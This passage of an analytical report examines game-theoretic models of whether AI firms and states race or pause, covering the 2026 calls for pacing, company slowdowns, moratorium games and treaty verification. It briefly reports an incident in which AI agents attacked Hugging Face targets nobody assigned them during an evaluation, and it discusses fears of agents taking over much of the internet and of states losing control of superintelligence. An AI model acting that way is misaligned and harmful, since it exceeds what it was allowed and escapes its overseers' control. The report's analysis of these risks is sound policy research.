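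Firms can also be too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile, because they lose growth during the pause while their existing systems remain dangerous. At a hazard of 4%, two evenly matched firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about two years, which is enough to undo one year of excess racing. If they were further ahead of safety than that, they would keep racing, although both would have chosen to pace if they had started at the threshold.

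### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Faster safety progress favors pacing because the firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. With a constant hazard, the boundaries in the example move as follows.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 2% |

At a hazard of 4%, the firms therefore race if safety progress is slow but pace themselves if it is fast. Safety research helps in this model by raising the threshold and making the firms more willing to wait for it.

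Faster safety research doesn't always end the race. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety research also keeps a racing firm closer to the threshold, where the danger is small. With the example's other values, if each unit of capability above the threshold adds no more than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly hazard, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as racing.

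Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race, because impatient firms care less about the dangerous later years. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing.

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5.3% | Pacing only |
| 10% | 4.4% | Both |
| 20% | 2.7% | Racing only |

The danger is the same in every row, but a company whose investors want their money back quickly may race where a more patient company would slow down.

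### How much risk an equilibrium can contain

The strategies above depend only on where the firms stand now, but firms might also punish a rival for its past actions. Fudenberg and Koh consider a "grim trigger", in which both firms pace until one of them departs from the plan, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every level of capability the firms will pass through. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one.

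Cooperation of this kind isn't necessarily safe. If profits respond strongly enough to a firm's own progress, both firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One firm develops above the threshold while the other holds back, and both accept some risk of disaster.

At low hazards, memory may not help. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts on the threshold is a permanent race. With the example's profits and a hazard of 2%, this requires a discount rate above about 17%.

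Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, which holds in any equilibrium. A firm can always pause, and its rival then has a reason to be careful too, because a disaster would end the rival's own profits. Pausing therefore guarantees the firm a minimum value. The rival can reason in the same way, and repeating the argument raises the minimum further. An equilibrium has to give each firm at least that much, which rules out paths with too great a chance of early disaster. The limit applies only if safety advances at more than half the speed of racing and the discount rate is above α. The running numbers here fall just outside those conditions.

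### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

Pacing has worked so far because a firm can't speed up without its rival noticing. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a deployment lag of L years. A new model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after the lag.

A firm can then race in secret for L years and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. With a lag of six months and g = 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed development. In the example, this lead raises the firm's later profits by about 1% for as long as no disaster occurs. The longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard.

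| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | None |
| 3.1% | 9 months |
| 3.5% | 4 years |
| 4% | 9 years |
| 5% or more | Any |

At 5% or more, racing isn't worth the danger even against a rival that never reacts, so secrecy makes no difference. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag under the looser definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this part.

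These lags are long because the example describes a slow industry. If all its yearly rates, including the discount rate and the hazard, were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long. Nine years would become about eleven months, and nine months would become less than four weeks.

The assumption that an AI model is harmless until deployment is out of date, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret risks an accident before it earns anything, which makes cheating less tempting. But the accident could also happen before the rival knew there was a race.

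Elon Musk, who owns another AI developer, endorsed Amodei's call. However, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities out of public use. In this model, doing so would lengthen the lag and make pacing harder to sustain.

Outside inspectors could shorten it. Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with nearly as much access as an employee, and called this the key step in verifying any commitment on pace. Anthropic said on October 15 that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the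 design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given less than the full access they promised because they have intellectual property to protect. METR's reports are also limited for Fudenberg and Koh's purposes, because they cover risks, incidents and safety practices, while a rival deciding whether to keep pacing needs to know how capable the unreleased models are. A report that omits those capabilities, or takes six months to appear, does little to shorten the lag.

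### Testing the assumptions

The model has only two firms, while the real industry has many, and companies further back complain that a slowdown would protect the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which he estimates is about six months behind, says that whoever has the strongest model at the time of a freeze would dominate the market. That is a good objection to freezing every company where it stands, but it doesn't apply to the pacing strategy, under which a follower races until it has caught up. However, the strategy is less attractive to a leader than the outcome Amodei hopes for, in which coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

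A follower that copies the leader, as Chinese labs do, may also be unable to race at full speed on its own. ChinaTalk suggests that if American labs held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would get the material they copy about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. Secrecy would then slow the follower, and the leader would lose less by waiting than Fudenberg and Koh assume. A lag has the opposite effect when the rival doesn't copy, because secrecy alarms it.

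Both firms in the model also know the hazard. If one thought it was 2% a year and the other 4%, the first would race and the second couldn't count on pacing. People in the industry disagree at least that much. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia doesn't accept that AI needs to slow down. Companies would also struggle to compare capabilities. OpenAI proposes to track capabilities by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate it differently.

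Four more assumptions affect how large the hazard must be before pacing pays:

- Safety progresses at the same speed whatever the firms do. If pacing freed researchers for safety work and raised g from 0.5 to 0.7, the firms would accept it at lower hazards. Each might also leave the work to the other, since both benefit from a higher threshold.
- Top speed is constant. Amodei thinks AI progress has accelerated drastically since the summer of 2026 because AI helps to build its successors. If racing gets faster and safety research doesn't, pacing means giving up more growth.
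- Development costs nothing. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, points out that training costs billions of dollars while most business customers don't use the best models they could already buy. A company may therefore save money by slowing down.
- The firms ignore everyone else's losses. Liability, or a founder's wish to stay alive, would make a disaster more costly to them.

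The table shows the effect of each change on the break-even hazard in the example.

| Change to the example | Hazard above which both firms prefer pacing |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Pacing raises g from 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.8% |
| Racing is half as fast again, safety progress unchanged | 6% |
| Racing uses up a fifth of profit, pacing nothing | 1.6% |
| A disaster also costs each firm seven years of profit | 2% |
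| A third firm, which hurts each of the others as much as they hurt each other | 1% |

A third competitor makes restraint more attractive because joint progress then raises profits by only 2% a year. It also gives each firm another rival to watch. Most of the changes to the basic model favor pacing, so that model may be too pessimistic about what firms want. The exception is faster racing, which has the largest upward effect and is the change that worries Amodei most.

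### The calls for pacing in 2026

The phrase "pacing the frontier" became common in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement with that title. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the statement urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes it as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary.

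Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. His reasons were recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) and the Hugging Face attack, in which a large group of agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. With current models to study, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

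His plan consisted of embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he wanted a speed between zero and one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing saw the essay as an attempt to hold China back.

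An open agreement between the companies may also be illegal. NPR reported in September that four customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow development, and UA.News says OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, because each holds back for fear of the other's response. But fear of a price war can keep prices high in the same way, so the lack of an agreement might not satisfy a court.

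### What the companies did

OpenAI had already slowed down in August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. OpenAI explained that developing and testing models internally had become riskier, and it used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The headline suggests that at least one competitor, Meta, was speeding up.

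Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training (the long first stage of building a model) of its next frontier system by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

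Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that some of these models hadn't met Anthropic's standards, and that the company limited internal use of one while it continued testing.

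This was only a slowdown. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that smaller research projects continued, which would make up part of the lost time. Anthropic had also announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

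If safety research moves at half the speed of racing, a six-week pause makes up for three weeks of racing. That is very little compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. According to Mathur, Amodei replied that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A delay may be a large setback for one company and still do little for safety. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the pause if safety and security haven't improved enough by January.

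OpenAI responded within hours with a policy proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the next level's risks before moving up. This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold. OpenAI also warned that without common rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones. OpenAI had copied Anthropic's offer of transparency in September, but the article mentions no delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's in November.

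We can't tell from Anthropic's decision which of the model's three ranges the industry is in. A company might slow down alone because it thinks the danger is above the upper boundary, expects others to follow, cares about more than profit, or expects the delay to cost it little. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News, but this is only weak evidence that investors weren't worried, because a broker also recommended the shares and an index added them that day.

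Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint, so he proposes a law requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Sambad English reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. A legal waiting period would matter most below Fudenberg and Koh's lower boundary, where companies prefer to race even if each can see everything the other does, so better monitoring can't produce a slowdown. In the example, that range includes a yearly hazard of 2%, which adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within 20 years.

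## States choosing between a race and a moratorium

A legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would bind only the companies of the country that passed it. Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence think no government would accept one, because a state that stopped would fall behind a state that carried on. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a simple game to test this argument for self-interested states. They find that such states would sometimes prefer to stop, provided they think losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning.

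### The moratorium game

Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which makes its superintelligence safe but slows the state down.

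A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

If both states make the same choice, the one that is ahead by Δ in capability wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures how much luck matters. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one of the two states always builds it. Racing against a rival that pauses works like an extra lead of 0.15. With B = 0.15/σ, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

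0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)),

and should pause even against a racing rival if

0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.85 × W × (1 − P) × (e^B − 1).

The left side is the risk multiplied by the difference between a safe win and a catastrophe. The right side is what the state gains from a better chance of winning.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first condition requires C to be at least 1.6 and the second requires it to be at least 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both pause, so the outcome depends on trust. If C is above 8.9, both pause.

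A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses while the laggard races for C between 1.4 and 3.6.

### When the best reply changes

Suppose two equal states, with σ = 0.1, value a safe win at 100, a defeat at 0 and a loss of control at −200. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. With a 15% risk of losing control, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 200), or 45. The table gives one state's payoffs at the same risk.

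| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 50 | −6.3 |
| Race | 45 | 12.5 |

If the speed advantage from racing stays the same, a state's best reply to a pausing rival is to race when the risk is below 12.9% and to pause when it is above. Against a racing rival, the threshold is 36.7%. Each state's best reply is therefore to copy the other when the risk is between 12.9% and 36.7%. At the running example's risk of 50%, each state would pause whatever the other did.

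| Change to the example | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 12.9% | above 36.7% |
| Loss of control costs 1,000 | above 3.5% | above 13.7% |
| The loser still gets 30 | above 9.1% | above 28.9% |
| Luck matters twice as much | above 8.8% | above 15.7% |
| Defeat is as bad as losing control | above 38.8% | above 63.5% |
| Pausing means stopping completely | above 16.7% | never |

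The last row shows a weakness in the original game by Roussel and colleagues. States that pause still build superintelligence, only more carefully, and a state that pauses while an equal rival races wins 18% of the time. Waiting also has no downside for them except a lower chance of winning.

In a real moratorium, development stops. If each state values a world without superintelligence at 50, a moratorium can still be an equilibrium when the risk is above 16.7%. But Tan's cancellation effect also applies here. A state that stops alone guarantees its rival's victory and still faces the full risk of the rival's launch, so racing is the better response to a racing rival at any risk below 100%.

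### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who favor racing usually see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from that view and revises it in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
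| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The two philosophers stress that only the order of the numbers matters. The first step therefore makes the race more tragic without giving either side a reason to stop, because each side still does better by racing alone than by mutual restraint. The case for restraint depends on the other two steps.

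On the second step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance may require a lead of many capability levels, and that rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. The third step is harder to assess because it raises the value of restraint from 3 to 5 based on what cooperation and deterrence might achieve.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption is itself a reason not to race, because it implies three dangers:

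- War. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but hiding such a large project would be very hard. If the rival can steal the technology instead, the lead disappears.
- Loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to jump so fast that methods of control can't keep up.
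- Concentrated power. The few people who controlled the system would dominate their own country as well as its enemies.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. This follows if governments weigh all three dangers as the paper does. It is doubtful that they weigh the third, concentration of power, that way, since the leaders who decide whether to race may be the people who would gain the power.

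How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on what it loses by holding back alone and what it loses by racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. The threshold is 33% in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final matrix and 79% in the payoff table above. It is so high in that table because racing alone is only slightly worse than pausing together, even though a mutual race is far worse. A state may therefore need a lot of trust to hold back, even if a mutual race would be disastrous.

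### The case for racing

The case for racing is strongest if defeat would be permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race to AGI. A government that considers domination by its rival as bad as human extinction would race at any risk up to 39%, even if it knew its rival would pause.

A low estimate of the danger also leads states to race. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, well below the 12.9% threshold. Supporters of racing also argue that a slowdown would delay safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study, and that earlier superintelligence would bring cures sooner.

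The third argument is that the rival won't stop. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it and accept the 10% risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race, and point out that racing makes a rival more likely to race as well. They don't say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to. Their argument is good when the other government is undecided, but it doesn't help a government that has strong evidence that its rival has already started.

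### Cheating and detection

Roussel and colleagues' game leaves out cheating, but the payoff table can include it. Suppose both states have agreed to pause, and one considers racing in secret. If inspectors catch it, both states race from then on. The table gives the lowest probability of detection that deters cheating, and how confident a state must be in its rival to pause without inspections.

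| Risk from racing | Payoff from undetected cheating | Payoff from a mutual race | Detection needed | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76.9 | 45 | 84% | no level is enough |
| 5% | 69.5 | 37.5 | 61% | no level is enough |
| 10% | 57.2 | 25 | 22% | no level is enough |
| 15% | 45 | 12.5 | none | 79% |
| 25% | 20.4 | −12.5 | none | 26% |
| 50% | −40.9 | −75 | none | none |

At a 5% risk, for example, keeping the agreement is worth 50. Cheating is worth 69.5 if undetected and 37.5 if detected, so a state does better by keeping the agreement once the chance of detection reaches 61%. If pausing means stopping completely, the required chance of detection rises from 61% to 74% at a 5% risk and from 22% to 44% at a 10% risk.

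Detection also has to come early. If a state caught cheating late kept half of its gains, no detection rate would deter it at a 5% risk. A penalty that lowered a caught state's payoff by 20 would reduce the detection rate needed to deter cheating at that risk from 61% to 37%.

At a 15% risk, neither state wants to cheat, but each may still fear that the other will. If a state initially thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, and inspections that would catch a cheat 73% of the time find nothing, its confidence that the rival will comply rises to the necessary 79%. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification can work even if it is far from perfect, provided both governments consider the race dangerous enough.

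### Disagreement, outsiders and domestic firms

States may disagree about the danger. Suppose one believes the risk is 20% and the other 5%. Without inspections, the less worried state races whatever the other does, and the more worried one races in response. If inspections have a 61% chance of detecting a violation, a moratorium can hold, because the more worried state would resume racing if it caught the other.

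If the more worried state put the risk at 40%, however, it would prefer to keep pausing even after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to race wouldn't be credible, so the rival could cheat openly. A very worried state therefore needs some other penalty, such as economic sanctions.

A third state outside the agreement makes pausing less attractive to the two superpowers in it. Suppose the third state would never beat a superpower that raced, but might build superintelligence while both superpowers paused. At a 15% risk, a 7% chance of the third state building it during a pause is enough to make each superpower race. At a 25% risk, both would still pause if that chance were as high as about 30%.

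Domestic firms could also change the result. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost the race may consider a catastrophe no worse than losing. If such firms determined national policy, the state would race against a pausing rival at any risk below 39%. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues say that a party facing an election every four years may prefer policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

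### What verification would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty to stop its development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

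Governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to the chips to check that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

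Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so counting chips isn't enough. If that continued, within five years developers could match the capability of a training run at today's legal limit while using too few operations to require monitoring. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

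States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and possibly stronger measures to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead and might expose sensitive information and give authoritarian governments new tools. They also say it is hard to predict how well verification and enforcement would work.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detection. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military and civilian uses apart and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy, and that superintelligence projects meet both conditions. The first condition seems doubtful when companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop stronger models. The draft treaty therefore needs inspectors inside ordinary data centers.

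### Whether the two governments are close to a deal

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These events are evidence that officials take the danger more seriously, but they don't show that officials fear it more than they fear losing the race.

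Other evidence points towards racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development. President Trump and the Chinese government both reacted badly to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which suggests trust is still low.

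China may not be racing as hard as Americans assume, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public statements or investments that it was racing to AGI. If that is still true, an American decision to race, made for fear that China is already racing, could cause China to start.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to pause, which differ in how long they can last and how they can go wrong.

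In the first kind of pause, the front-runner uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also agrees to stop. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. But he thinks current leads are a few months, which leaves little time for safety work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

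A government moratorium can last longer, but it may drive development underground or into less careful countries. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public has less oversight and a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power. Companies might also put their effort into paperwork that does not improve safety. Bostrom expects that a moratorium is more likely to outlast its usefulness if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

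An international prohibition could last longest. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They design their own agreement to last for decades if necessary. Bostrom worries that tight enforcement would leave nowhere for development to resume and might lead to a global totalitarian system. With loose enforcement, he thinks, only the least cooperative states and secret programs would continue. For a close race, he suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers are idle.

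A temporary pause could become permanent if people keep putting off the frightening step of ending it. It could also become permanent if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each group would gain by waiting a few decades, and by then a new group with the same interests would have replaced it.

In the running example, the best launch date for a healthy 30-year-old was 22 years away. If a new 30-year-old took over the decision every year, each would postpone the launch until the risk fell to about 0.3%, which takes 50 years. The pause would still end because safety keeps improving, but it would be permanent if progress stalled while the risk was above that level.

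The formal models include some of these effects and leave out others.

| How a pause can go wrong | Where the models include it |
|---|---|
| A rival catches up | Gan's deadline; Fudenberg and Koh's two firms |
| Someone develops AI in secret | Fudenberg and Koh's deployment lag; the detection table above |
| Other dangers do harm during the pause | Binder's background hazard; Gan's state risk |
| Progress is faster afterwards (overhang) | Gan's growing computing power |
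| Less careful developers take over | Partly, in Tan's "saviour premium" |
| The military takes control, or enforcement becomes oppressive | Not included |
| An early pause seems pointless and discredits later ones | Not included |
| The pause becomes permanent | Not included |

The omissions are mostly political and matter more for a long prohibition than for a front-runner's short delay. Leaving them out tends to make long pauses look better than they are. Bostrom also lists possible benefits that the models leave out, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause fails.
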